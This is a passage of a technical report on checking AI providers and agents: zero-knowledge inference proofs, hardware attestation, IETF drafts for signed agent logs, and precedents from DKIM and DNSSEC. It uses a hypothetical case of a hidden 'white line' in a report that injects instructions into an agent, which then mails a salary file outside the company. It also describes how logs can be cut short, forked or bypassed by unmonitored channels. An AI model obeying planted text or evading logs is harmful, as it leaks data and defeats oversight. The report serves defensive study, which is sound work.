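An outside auditor can't run TOPLOC or DiFR on a closed model, because its owner won't hand over the weights. The owner can instead provide a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Earlier proof systems were extremely slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one of them, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Such systems also prove a whole-number approximation of the model, which can give different answers from the version the provider runs.

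Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a system released in November, proves statements about the provider's ordinary computation instead:

1. The provider publishes an identifier called `model_id`, a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden system prompt and sampling rule. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Outsiders can't read what is inside, and the provider can't change it without publishing a new one.
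2. The customer includes a fresh random number in the request, which prevents the provider from replaying an old answer with its old proof.
3. The provider's usual software produces the answer and records the intermediate results. The provider then commits to this record.
4. A hash of the commitment and the answer selects which parts of the computation to check. The provider can't predict the selection and do only those parts honestly.
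5. The provider proves that each selected part follows from its inputs, within a rounding tolerance worked out for that operation, and that the selected tokens follow the sampling rule.
6. Anyone with the `model_id`, the request, the answer and the proof can verify the result on an ordinary computer.

The tolerance in step 5 has to fit the provider's real software, or the check will reject answers from honest providers. Song found that a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, rounded more coarsely than the declared tolerance allowed. In one model, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two types of operation exceeded the limit, by up to 31 times. Switching to more precise arithmetic fixed this but reduced the server's output by 1–3%.

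### An exact check on the prompt, a loose one on the answer

The proof checks the hidden system prompt exactly, whichever parts of the computation the hash selects. If Grok had run under this system, whoever changed its prompt on 14 May would have had to publish a new `model_id`, or Grok's answers would have had no valid proofs. The public would have known that something had changed in the middle of the night, but not what. xAI would have needed another proof to show that the committed prompt was the one on GitHub.

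The check on the computation is far looser. At the default settings, the proof system accepts an answer if just under half of the computation is wrong, or if just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. It detects errors with near certainty only above that threshold. If at least half of the tokens are bad, each random check has at least an even chance of finding one, so the probability that all 105 checks miss is at most 2^-105. A provider could retry until the checks happened to miss every bad token, but the probability of succeeding within 2^64 attempts is at most 2^-41.

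There are three groups of 105 checks, one for tokens and two for different parts of the computation. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% increases the total from 315 to 2,073 checks, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Even at 10%, a provider could change "margins fell" to "margins grew" in a long summary and still produce a valid proof. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee.

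The proof also doesn't identify the machine that did the work. It shows that the provider has a valid computation, within those thresholds, that leads from the request to the answer. The provider could have run it in another country, or repeated it after sending the answer. Song argues that doing so doesn't save the provider money, since a valid computation costs at least as much whenever and wherever the provider runs it. The proof doesn't assure a customer who needs the quarterly report to stay on particular servers that it did, because the provider could have copied the report anywhere.

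### What the proof costs

For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Song's system took 570 seconds to prove an answer that the model had generated in 5.5 seconds, or about 103 times as long. The proof was 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor verified it in 11 seconds. This version makes 153 checks and relies on the customer or an auditor to supply the random selection after the provider has committed. An earlier run with 315 checks and no outside help took about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer.

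Song also generated a proof for an answer from a four-billion-parameter model, but with only six checks, far too few for the stated guarantee. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Song demonstrated only one component. The leading commercial models are larger still, so the amount of computation needed to prove their answers is unknown.

To make this affordable, Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers, which would roughly double the provider's computing bill. A provider that altered one answer would have a 1% chance of having to prove it, while one that altered 300 would have a 95% chance of having to prove at least one. Like DiFR, the scheme would deter routine cheating better than it would deter a single targeted change.

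The system rejected all 13 kinds of cheating that Song tried on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, including a changed system prompt, and accepted the honest answer. Song designed both the attacks and the defence. The proof checker Lean has checked much of the mathematics, but not yet the connection between those proofs and the software that builds the checks. The design relies on hash functions rather than elliptic curves, so the doubts about P-256 don't affect it.

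### Servers that attest to their software

Hardware attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a statement signed by the processor. The signature is useful because a chain of trust connects the chip's manufacturer to the program that handles the request:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it, and the chip records the hashes.
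3. The serving program creates a new key pair for communicating with customers.
4. The customer's software sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the recorded hashes and the program's new public key.
5. The customer's software checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the hashes with those of the code it expects. It then encrypts the request so that only the attested program can read it.

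Without the encryption in step 5, a provider could show the customer a report from one server and answer from another. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old report.

The report covers the system prompt only if the developer arranges it. The prompt can be part of the software that the server hashes at startup, or the serving program can add a hash of the prompt to the report. A company that edits its prompt every week may prefer to load it from a database. The report would then cover the program that loads the prompt but not the prompt itself, and a change like the one to Grok would leave every hash the same. Model weights also have to be hashed for the report to cover them. Somebody also has to examine the published code, because a matching hash shows only that the server is running that code, which may have bugs.

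Some companies already use attestation for AI. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the server software in a public log, and its devices send requests only to servers that attest to running a version in that log. Nvidia's H100 chips extend attestation to the graphics processor, where most of a large model's computation takes place, and cloud companies rent out servers with this feature.

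Attestation adds much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which protected mode reduced output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Song nevertheless rejects this approach because customers have to trust the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Researchers have also published attacks in which someone with physical access to a server taps the connection between processor and memory to extract secrets, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. The provider that the customer wants to check often has this access.

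### Choosing a method

| | Re-running with TOPLOC or DiFR | Proof with FlashProve-Next | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes about the prompt | the output is statistically consistent with a prompt the auditor knows | the provider used the hidden prompt it had committed to | the server loaded a particular prompt, if the report covers it |
| Weights needed by the checker | yes | no | no |
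| Cost | a fast extra run for each answer checked | about 100 to 1,000 times the original computation, on a small model | about 3–15% of a server's output |
| Whom the customer must trust | the auditor | whoever checked the proof system and its software | the chip's manufacturer, the code's reviewers and anyone with physical access |

For a closed model, attestation is the only one of these methods with low enough overhead to use on every request. A company worried about its provider's staff tapping the hardware could also ask for occasional zero-knowledge proofs, once such proofs work for models of the size it uses. With an open model, a customer can check a sample of answers by re-running the prompts.

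Providers have their own weights, so they can also re-run outputs to catch internal mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. If xAI had re-run a sample of Grok's answers with the approved prompt, it would probably have noticed the change of 14 May quickly, since TOPLOC detected even a short instruction about tacos. The result would have helped xAI's engineers, but the public would still have had to trust the company's account of it.

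## Draft internet standards for signed records of agent sessions

If the salary file has left the company, an investigator needs to know what the agent did at each step, not only which model wrote the final answer. The agent's log should record this, but the company responsible for the email usually controls the log, and each vendor uses its own format. Several authors have therefore proposed common formats for signed logs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standards for email and much of the rest of the internet.

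### Five kinds of entry under one signature

The broadest proposal comes from Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*. Their record of a session has five kinds of entry:

- a message from the user or the agent;
- a tool call, with its arguments;
- the tool's result;
- a passage of the model's reasoning, in plain text or encrypted;
- a system event, such as the start of the session or a change of permissions.

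The record also names the model and, separately, the program that made the recording. The separation is useful because an agent that controls its own recording can leave things out.

The format makes timestamps optional in every type of entry, although Birkholz and colleagues cite them as meeting legal requirements. It also has no dedicated entry type for the system prompt, which would have been the most useful part of a record of Grok's behaviour on 14 May. A recorder can store the prompt as a system event but is not required to.

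To sign the record, the recording software puts all of it in a COSE_Sign1 envelope, a standard container with a single signature. The signature covers the content and a protected header that identifies the signer. An unprotected header holds a summary with the session number, the agent's vendor and the start and end times, so people can sort records without opening them. The signature doesn't cover this summary, so anyone who handles the record can change the vendor or the end time without invalidating the signature. A careful reader therefore has to compare the summary with the signed content.

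The draft by Birkholz and colleagues states that a valid signature shows who produced the record, not whether its contents are true, and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. The company has some time to make such changes, because the software signs only at the end of the conversation or at set checkpoints. In slides for an IETF meeting in March, Birkholz and colleagues overstated what the signature shows, promising "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

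### The rules that call for logs

Birkholz and colleagues justify the format largely by citing record-keeping rules. They compare eleven laws, standards and guidance documents, including the EU's AI Act, the PCI DSS standard for companies that handle payment cards, and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. They find eleven common requirements, such as automatic logging, protection against alteration and a minimum retention period.

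These rules give companies a reason to keep logs, but not always to sign them. The AI Act, as quoted in the draft, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", and an unsigned log could meet that requirement. The draft's examples of rules against altering records come from PCI DSS, FedRAMP, the auditing standard SOC 2 and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

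The draft lists the AI Act as in force since August 2024, but a law's duties can apply long after it enters into force. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Its requirement that companies report actively exploited vulnerabilities has applied since 11 September 2026.

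The draft also lists retention periods of six months for the AI Act, twelve for PCI DSS and thirty for FedRAMP, of which eighteen may be in cold storage. It recommends keeping records for at least twelve months, which is eighteen months less than the period it lists for FedRAMP, which covers cloud suppliers to the US government.

### A log cut short and a log in two versions

Suppose the white line in the quarterly report succeeds, and the company keeps a hash chain of the session. The table uses the earlier toy rule, in which each new fingerprint is the remainder when 3 times the previous fingerprint plus the new number is divided by 97. The entry numbers stand in for the text.

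| Entry | Number | Full log | Cut log | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager asks for a summary to go to the board | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2. Agent calls the document reader | 24 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 3. Reader returns the report | 37 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4. Agent mails the salary file to an outside address | 58 | 3 | | |
| 4. Agent mails the summary to the board | 41 | | | 83 |
| 5. Mail client confirms | 60 | 69 | | 18 |

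In the cut log, the company has deleted entries 4 and 5. The other three fingerprints are correct, so the log looks like a session that ended after the agent read the report. If the company signed a checkpoint after entry 3, even someone without the company's key could present the log up to that checkpoint as the whole session.

In the second version, the company has replaced entry 4 and recomputed the rest. It can sign both versions and give its insurer the log that ends in 69 and its auditor the one that ends in 18. Each log passes every check on its own. The insurer and the auditor would discover the conflict only if they compared their copies.

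### What an independent witness adds

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements with an outside service. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to this transparency service, which checks it against a published policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. An auditor can later check both the statement and the receipt.

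Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, applies this to agents. The company that runs the agent is the issuer, and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the transparency service. For each record, the company computes

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash || previous chain hash || time || agent's identifier)

and the custodian checks that the new record follows the last one it accepted.

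Suppose the company registers each entry as the agent works, and after the fifth, the custodian's log ends in 69. If the company shows an auditor only the first three entries, the auditor can ask the custodian for the latest record and find that two are missing. The auditor needs to make this request because Emirdag's four-step check compares each record with the one before it, so the first three entries would pass, each with a genuine receipt.

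The company can't get a receipt for the second version because its entry 4 has to follow fingerprint 14, and the latest fingerprint in the custodian's log is now 69. But if the company registers only the false version, the custodian will accept it, and everyone will see the same false log.

A dishonest custodian could itself keep two logs. The insurer and the auditor could prove this by comparing receipts, since the custodian would have signed both 3 and 83 for the same position. Emirdag acknowledges that a company and custodian working together can fabricate or suppress records without being detected by people who rely only on that custodian's receipts. If one organisation is both company and custodian, the protection against tampering is lost.

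Emirdag also writes that the chain hash in a receipt gives the same structural guarantee as a proof from a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then pairs of pairs, up to a single value. But to connect an old receipt to the end of a chain a million records later, an auditor has to recompute a million links, while about 20 hashes would be enough with a Merkle tree of that size.

### Actions that leave no gap

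Emirdag numbers the records consecutively and treats a missing number as evidence of suppression. This works if someone removes a record after the software has numbered it. But if the agent sends the salary file through a network connection that the recording software doesn't monitor, the software never creates a record, so no number is missing, and the company's and custodian's logs both end at entry 3. In one of the two arrangements that Emirdag permits, the custodian numbers records on arrival, so a record that the company never submits leaves no gap.

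The recorded times have a similar weakness. The custodian must reject a record captured more than 300 seconds before submission, but the company supplies the capture time. The custodian's own timestamp shows only that the record existed by that time, not when the agent acted.

Evidence of a missing record therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a bank or a mail server. Emirdag's format has a field for outside references, so an auditor could take the bank's list of payments and look for any without a matching record. This should work well for payments, but it is much less help with a file sent to a stranger's server, whose owner has no reason to cooperate.

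### What each record claims

The other proposals cover different moments in an agent's work. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) records what an agent did, for whom, under which policy and with what verdict. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) records the decision to allow, deny or challenge an action before the agent's software sends it out.

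Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol starts even earlier, with a person's authorisation. A signed token ties that authorisation to a session and to the chain of signed delegations that follows. If the manager's assistant passes the mailing to a second agent, an auditor with the issuer's public key can trace the email back to the manager's request. Unlike AP2's payment mandates, the token isn't specific to purchases.

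| Record | What a valid one supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation record (Birkholz and colleagues) | the signer gave this account of the session | whether the account is complete or true |
| Action receipt (Toraman) | the signer recorded this action, policy and verdict | whether the action had the intended effect |
| Execution record (Emirdag) | the company reported this action by a certain time | actions it didn't report |
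| Permit (Munoz) | the signer recorded this decision on a proposed action | whether the action then took place |
| Delegation token (Dalugoda) | these delegations follow from this authorisation | whether an agent described its delegation honestly |

Toraman revised the receipts in August to make their limits explicit. A receipt doesn't show that the agent was right, that the recorded inputs were true, or that a named person approved the exact action beforehand. A company that needs evidence of approval would have to add something like a permit or a delegation token.

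The delegation token shares the weaknesses of a log signed by one party. In the first version, all signatures come from a single issuer's key, so the issuer could write two different chains for the same session. Anyone could also remove the last few delegations and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. Registering each step with a transparency service would help with both problems.

By design, Emirdag's records also cover only "material" actions, such as payments, contracts, access to regulated data and decisions that affect someone's rights. Exporting the salary file would probably qualify, but the company's own software determines whether it does. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution in a single audit, which would make it easier to notice if any of them is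 missing.

### Who is behind the drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires after six months. A draft gains standing when a working group adopts it, and its file name then normally begins with "draft-ietf". None of these agent drafts has a name that begins this way. The first version of Toraman's draft lists SCITT as its working group, but an author can fill in that field without the group's agreement.

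Birkholz and colleagues have been looking for an IETF working group to take on their draft. It was on the agenda for a 16 March IETF session that directs new proposals to suitable groups. They preferred a new working group and named vCon, which standardises records of conversations such as phone calls, as the alternative. The vCon group discussed the draft on 22 July. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, the group didn't decide whether to adopt it, and one participant suggested extending the group's charter to cover agent sessions after it finishes its current work. Birkholz and colleagues published a second version on 31 August, again without naming a working group.

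The SCITT group has not adopted the agent profiles either. The agenda for its July IETF meeting included a call to adopt a different profile and a 23-minute discussion of the group's future.

Many of the authors have a commercial interest. Emirdag works for VERIDIC, which publishes the specification that the execution records follow. Toraman is at NordenSoft, Munoz at Keel API and Dalugoda at the security company Helixar. Heldt's address is at xor.tech. Birkholz works at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, and co-wrote the SCITT architecture. The August version of the conversation draft credits contributors from NVIDIA, Ericsson, Amazon's cloud division, Huawei and Strolid, so interest extends beyond small vendors.

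There is little sign yet of independent use of these formats. The implementation that Birkholz and colleagues linked in March is in the same repository as their draft. VERIDIC supplies the reference software for its own format. In July, the IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* listed three other drafts that cited the conversation format. Birkholz co-wrote one of them, and a contributor to the format wrote another.

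### Personal data in a permanent log

A complete record of the manager's session would contain the salary file if the agent had read it. Other records may contain passwords typed into a prompt, or a model's guesses about a user's health or politics. Birkholz and colleagues recommend rules for removing common kinds of sensitive data and controls on who can read the logs. They add that a company has to record each disclosure to an authority, and this second log may contain personal data too.

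The record also preserves the white line. If an investigator asks a language model to summarise the log, the line could hijack that model too. Birkholz and colleagues warn of this and require software to sanitise a record's content before passing it to an agent.

Data-protection law may require a company to erase personal data that the custodian of an append-only log has promised never to remove. Birkholz and colleagues suggest storing the personal data separately, deleting it once the required period ends, and keeping only cryptographic commitments. Emirdag replaces sensitive fields with their SHA-256 hashes before signing, but leaves requests for access and erasure to the custodian.

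A plain hash hides short data poorly. A field containing only a nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second would find the number in about a second. Adding a secret random value before hashing would prevent this, and deleting that value later would make the hash useless for guessing. Emirdag's format doesn't require this random value. Its rule for payments and regulated data also requires only that the company redact at least one field, so a record with a customer's name left in the summary could still pass.

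A single signature covers the whole session, so removing an entry after signing invalidates the signature. The IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* slides, from the July vCon meeting, recommend a separate record for each tool call when a company expects to redact or disclose only parts of a session. The company can then remove one record without affecting the others, but an auditor needs some other way to tell that a record is missing.

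Confidential reasoning limits what even a complete record can explain. The conversation format has a field for encrypted reasoning, so the company could store the block that Claude returned just before the email. But an auditor couldn't read it without Anthropic's help, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge. If the company registered a hash of the block with a custodian, it could at least show in a dispute with Anthropic that the block existed by a certain date, and neither side could substitute one made later.

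## Signed email and signed domain names as precedents for adoption

The draft formats for agent logs have few users so far, but so did most internet standards at the same age. Email and domain names are better guides to how adoption may go. Both were used for years before engineers added signatures, and the unsigned versions stayed in use afterward. Large senders now have to sign their email, but only about one in twenty .com names has signed records, even though the IETF published the current signing rules in 2005.

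### What a DKIM signature covers

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), an IETF standard since 2007, lets a mail server sign messages on behalf of its domain. When the manager emails the summary to the board, the company's server hashes the body and signs that hash along with chosen header fields, which must include the sender's address. The recipient's server fetches the public key from the domain's public records, recomputes the hash, and checks the signature.

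Mail servers often reformat messages slightly, so DKIM normalises the text before hashing it. Under its "relaxed" setting, the signer and the verifier both put header names in lower case, rejoin wrapped header lines, reduce runs of spaces to a single space, and ignore blank lines at the end of the message. An extra space between the words in "margins fell" therefore doesn't change the hash, but replacing "fell" with "grew" does.

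The relaxed setting would be risky for some of the text that agents read. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a condition, and the relaxed rule treats four leading spaces and eight as the same. Someone could reduce the indentation of a command that sends a file so that it runs without the approval check, and the signature would still pass. A format for prompts would therefore have to preserve every space, but verification would fail whenever a program trimmed one, as has already happened with Claude's reasoning blocks.

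### Why mailing lists break signatures

A mailing list typically adds its name to the subject line and a footer to the body, and either change can invalidate the sender's signature. DKIM has an option to sign only the first part of the body, so the signature stays valid when a list adds a footer, but also when an attacker appends text. An attacker targeting an agent could put the white line in this unsigned text at the end of a signed message.

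Under the DKIM standard, recipients should treat a message with a broken signature like one with no signature, so broken signatures did little harm at first. That changed with DMARC, a companion scheme that lets a domain's owner tell recipients how to handle mail that fails authentication. In April 2014, Yahoo asked recipients to reject such mail from its domain. Yahoo users' posts to mailing lists began to bounce, and many lists began replacing the author's address with their own. This got the posts through, but the sender field no longer identified the author.

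IETF participants have been drafting DKIM2, a successor to DKIM in which a mailing list would record its changes to a message so that recipients could undo them and check the original. This could work for a footer the list adds, but it won't work for a model's summary of a conversation, because nobody can reconstruct the conversation from the summary.

### Gmail's rule for bulk senders

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Google defines these as senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Bulk senders need DKIM, a published list of the servers allowed to send for their domain (SPF), and a DMARC policy, although they can set the policy to request no action on mail that fails the checks. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for its consumer mail in May 2025.

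Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. The figure counts messages with no authentication of any kind, so it doesn't show how many senders adopted DKIM.

However, most senders had adopted DKIM before the rule. Google reported in December 2013 that 76.9% of the non-spam mail reaching Gmail carried a DKIM signature. The 2024 rule therefore pushed the remaining bulk senders to adopt a 17-year-old standard. Google probably could not have imposed the rule in 2007 without losing a lot of mail that its users wanted.

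### How DNSSEC signs domain names

Before a browser opens a web site, a program called a resolver looks up the numerical address for the site's name. An attacker who forges the answer can send the user to another server. DNSSEC prevents this with a chain of signatures. For a .com site, the owner signs the site's address records, the .com registry signs a hash of the owner's key, and the operators of the root, the top level of the domain name system, sign a hash of the registry's key. A resolver needs only the root's public key to check the whole chain.

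The registry also signs a statement when a name has no key, so an attacker can't strip the signatures from a signed name and pass it off as unsigned. DKIM alone has no such protection, which is one reason DMARC exists.

Deployment figures for the two systems count different things:

| System | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| DKIM | 76.9% (2013) | non-spam messages arriving at Gmail with a signature |
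| DKIM | 28.1% (2022) | the million most popular web domains with DKIM enabled |
| DNSSEC | about 5% (2025) | .com names with signed records |
| DNSSEC | about 60% (2025) | .nl names with signed records |
| DNSSEC | about a third (2025) | internet users whose resolvers check signatures |

The 28.1% figure comes from a measurement study by Chuhan Wang and colleagues. It is probably an undercount, because a scanner has to guess the label under which a domain stores its DKIM key. The figure also predates Gmail's rule. The gap between the two DKIM figures also reflects how much mail comes from a few large senders. The last figure is an estimate by APNIC Labs, which uses online advertisements to test whether users' resolvers refuse a badly signed name.

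DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain's owner signs the name and the resolver checks the signature. If signing and checking were independent, about 1.7% of lookups of randomly chosen .com names would be protected. The Dutch registry got a much better result by giving registrars, the companies that sell domain names, a discount for every signed name.

### Who gains first, and who pays

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the Internet Architecture Board, compared eight cases. It found that a new protocol does best if it meets a real need, helps early adopters before everyone else has joined, and benefits the organisations that have to make changes. Good design and security mattered much less at first. Address translation, which lets a household share one internet address, spread quickly because the household could install it without asking anyone.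 Multicast, which sends one stream to many recipients, needed support from every router on the path and failed to spread between networks.

DKIM does fairly well by this standard, because the sender who does the work of signing gets mail that is more likely to reach the inbox. DNSSEC does poorly, because the domain owner has to do the signing and risk an outage, while the benefit goes to users whose resolvers check the signatures. That benefit is also small for web sites, since HTTPS already lets a browser detect most impostors.

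A company that signs its own system prompts and verifies them in its own software is in the same position as the household. It does the work and gets the benefit, and no outsider has to change anything. The same is true of a company that puts adapters around its own tools, as in Rajagopalan and Rao's design. A news site that signs its articles for other people's agents is closer to the domain owner, because the site does the work and the agents' users get most of the protection.

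NVIDIA's signatures for agent skills are an intermediate case. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a separate signature file that, by default, covers everything in the folder. A user who checks the signature benefits immediately, and software that doesn't recognise the file can ignore it.

### Unsigned traffic and old keys

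The whole internet can't switch to signatures on one day, so signed and unsigned traffic have to coexist. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, warns that attackers can then choose the weaker of two protocols, or pretend not to understand the stronger one. If an agent accepts unsigned documents, an attacker can delete a signature instead of forging it, so the agent needs to know in advance which documents should be signed. This information comes from the registry for DNSSEC and from DMARC for email, but prompts have no common equivalent.

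Signing keys can also cause failures. In September 2021, Slack turned on DNSSEC, had problems and withdrew its key record from the registry. Resolvers that had stored the old record kept rejecting Slack's now unsigned answers, and some users could not reach the service for up to a day. The operators of the DNS root delayed replacing its main key for the first time by a year, to October 2018, because they feared that some resolvers were not ready.

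DKIM's failures are usually harder to notice. In 2012, a mathematician noticed that Google was signing mail with a 512-bit key, which was short enough for an outsider to crack. He cracked it and used it to send a forged message to the company's founders. Keys for signing prompts would need similar care, since a stolen key could sign instructions for every agent that trusts it. An agent would also stop working if a botched key change made it reject everything. A company that both signs and verifies the prompts can repair this in an afternoon, but it can't do the same when thousands of outside publishers do the signing.

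### An agent that reads only signed text

*System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) proposes treating text for a model much as computers treat signed software. An artifact contains the text, metadata and a signature. Before the text enters the model's context, a policy enforcement point checks the signature against a "trust store", a list of public keys that the operator accepts.

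If the manager's assistant followed this rule strictly, the white line could reach the model only in a document that a trusted party had signed. The rule would block a stranger's planted text before the model read it, which the source labels inside the context window cannot do.

The agent could read almost nothing on the open web, because web publishers have no common practice of signing their text for agents. Suppose they adopted one as widely as .com owners have adopted DNSSEC, so that each page had a 5% chance of being signed. If the manager asked for a comparison of headsets based on ten pages, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the agent could read none of them.

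HTTPS already proves which site sent a page, so the agent could label text by site without any work by the publisher. But HTTPS protects only the connection, so the agent can't pass that proof to another agent along with the text. Neither HTTPS nor a page signature would distinguish the store's words from a customer review on the same page.

More signatures wouldn't settle whom to trust. Spammers sign their mail with DKIM too, because anyone can buy a domain and make a key. A valid signature helps a mail provider keep a record of how the signing domain has behaved, and the provider uses that record to decide what to do with the domain's mail. An agent's operator would have to judge web publishers in a similar way, because a trust store that included every publisher with a valid key would include attackers too.

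A proposal under review at the W3C, the web's main standards body, avoids this difficulty for scripts. A web page lists a public key, and the browser uses it to check the script's signature. The page's author has already chosen the script's supplier, but an agent searching the web usually doesn't know in advance whose pages it will find.

Keyfactor, a company that sells signing tools, accepts that many inputs are poor candidates for signing. Its criteria include whether somebody writes the input in a step separate from its execution, and whether an identifiable issuer has authority to issue it. System prompts and skills easily meet these criteria. Most web pages have no issuer with authority over the reader's agent, so Tretyakov's check is better used to decide which text may give instructions. Other text could enter with an untrusted label, as in the designs that enforce labels outside the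 model.

### Five intermediaries

Text often passes through several programs on its way to an agent. A document might travel through a search service, an MCP server, a gateway, a second agent and a program that manages the conversation. If each preserves the signature 90% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that it arrives intact is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

or 59%. To get 90% through all five, each would have to preserve about 97.9%.

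| Preserved at each step | Intact after five steps | Failures per 1,000 genuine documents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 410 |
| 99% | 95% | 49 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 5 |

Suppose an attacker adds one forged document to the thousand. In the first row, an agent that refuses every document without a valid signature blocks the forgery but also 410 genuine documents, which few companies would tolerate. If the agent accepts documents without one, the forgery gets in too. Email providers can accept messages with broken signatures because they also have spam filters, and an occasional bad message in an inbox is bearable. A mistake is more serious when an agent has access to the salary file.

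Real failures are not independent. A program that copies bytes may preserve every signature, but a single program that writes summaries anywhere in the chain leaves none intact. Removing intermediaries, or sending the original alongside the summary, would preserve more signatures than making each program slightly more reliable.

### The Model Context Protocol without signatures

The Model Context Protocol does not specify signatures for tool descriptions, calls or results. Its release of 28 July 2026 tightened the authorisation rules, but the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) does not include content signing. None of the protocol's 44 listed accepted or final proposals has a title about signing.

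The next release of the Model Context Protocol is due on 30 March 2027. The security priorities in its roadmap of 16 November are agent identity and DPoP, a method that ties an access token to a key so that a thief can't use the token alone. The client signs a short proof for each request. The standard proof covers the request's type and address, but not its content. The maintainers explain in a post that authorisation currently assumes a person with a browser, while more and more callers are agents acting for absent users. That is a sensible reason to work on identity first, but proposals outside the priorities will wait longer.

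Outsiders have proposed ways to fill the gap. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) wraps existing messages in a signed envelope and adds signatures for tool definitions, without changing the core protocol. Sharif posted a second version to the IETF in August, where it joins the competing drafts for agent records. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (2026), a research proposal from January, would add signed tool descriptions and an audit log, a layer it calls "underexplored".

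A gateway called cMCP, described in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), needs less cooperation. The company sends its agent's tool calls through software running in a protected area of a processor. The software applies a policy and signs a record of the decision. The tool's owner doesn't have to take part, so the record isn't yet evidence of what happens inside the tool. Siddique calls cMCP a developer preview.

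A company can get part of the benefit without signatures by hashing the tool descriptions it has reviewed and refusing to use any tool whose description has changed. The July release makes this slightly easier by recommending that servers list their tools in a fixed order, although the stated purpose is caching.

### Optional signatures in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) goes further, but only for the agent card, a file that gives an agent's name, skills and network address. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that version 0.3 added the signature field in July 2025 and that version 1.0 specified how to produce and check the signature. Signing is optional, and the specification recommends but does not require that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. It defines no such signature for the messages and results that agents then exchange.

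A valid signature prevents an intermediary from replacing the address in the card with an attacker's. Ghumare stresses that it does not show that the signer deserves trust. The signature's header may contain a web address for the public key, and a client that accepts any such address would accept an attacker's card signed with the attacker's key. The protocol has no standard registry of who owns each key. A correctly signed card can also contain a prompt injection in its descriptions, which go into the client's model.

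Normalisation may cause trouble here too. A2A's detailed rules keep an optional setting that has been explicitly set to "false", even though that is the default, but its short list of signing steps removes properties with default values. If two programmers follow different passages, their software would hash different text, and a genuine card would fail verification.

Support in software is uneven:

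- The official Python and JavaScript libraries include functions for signing and checking cards.
- AG2, a framework for building agents, treats signing and verifying as separate options that a developer has to turn on. Its example uses P-256, the elliptic curve now in doubt.
- Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a "trimmed" version of the card, and its listed fields do not include signatures.

There is no good count of how many cards are signed or how many clients check the signatures. Lumar, which tests websites for use by agents, found A2A on large platforms but could not verify any card publisher on the open web. This is weak evidence about adoption, because companies may use cards privately.

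### Whether a few firms could speed it up

The best argument for expecting faster adoption is that a few firms control most of the interfaces that software uses to reach leading models. Anthropic introduced its stricter reasoning check for new accounts in a single release, and those customers had to adapt. A model provider could similarly require signatures on every tool in its public directory. Tool developers want access to the provider's users, much as bulk senders want access to Gmail inboxes.

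The protocols also change quickly. MCP's July release removed sessions and the opening handshake, and testers had libraries for it in four languages before the final version came out. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to Model Context Protocol posts, and the foundation now houses A2A too. Thaler notes that a neutral organiser can get competitors to change at the same time, so that none fears losing customers by going first. The Internet Society did this for the launch of IPv6, a newer version of the internet's addressing system, and the Agentic AI Foundation could do the same for signed tools.

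But a provider has less control over the rest of the context. The customer's software usually gathers the documents and combines them, so the provider may see only the finished text. A provider that rejected unsigned web pages would make its assistant less useful than a competitor's. Publishers who don't want agents reading their pages have no reason to sign those pages, and customers can switch to open models if a provider's requirements become a burden.

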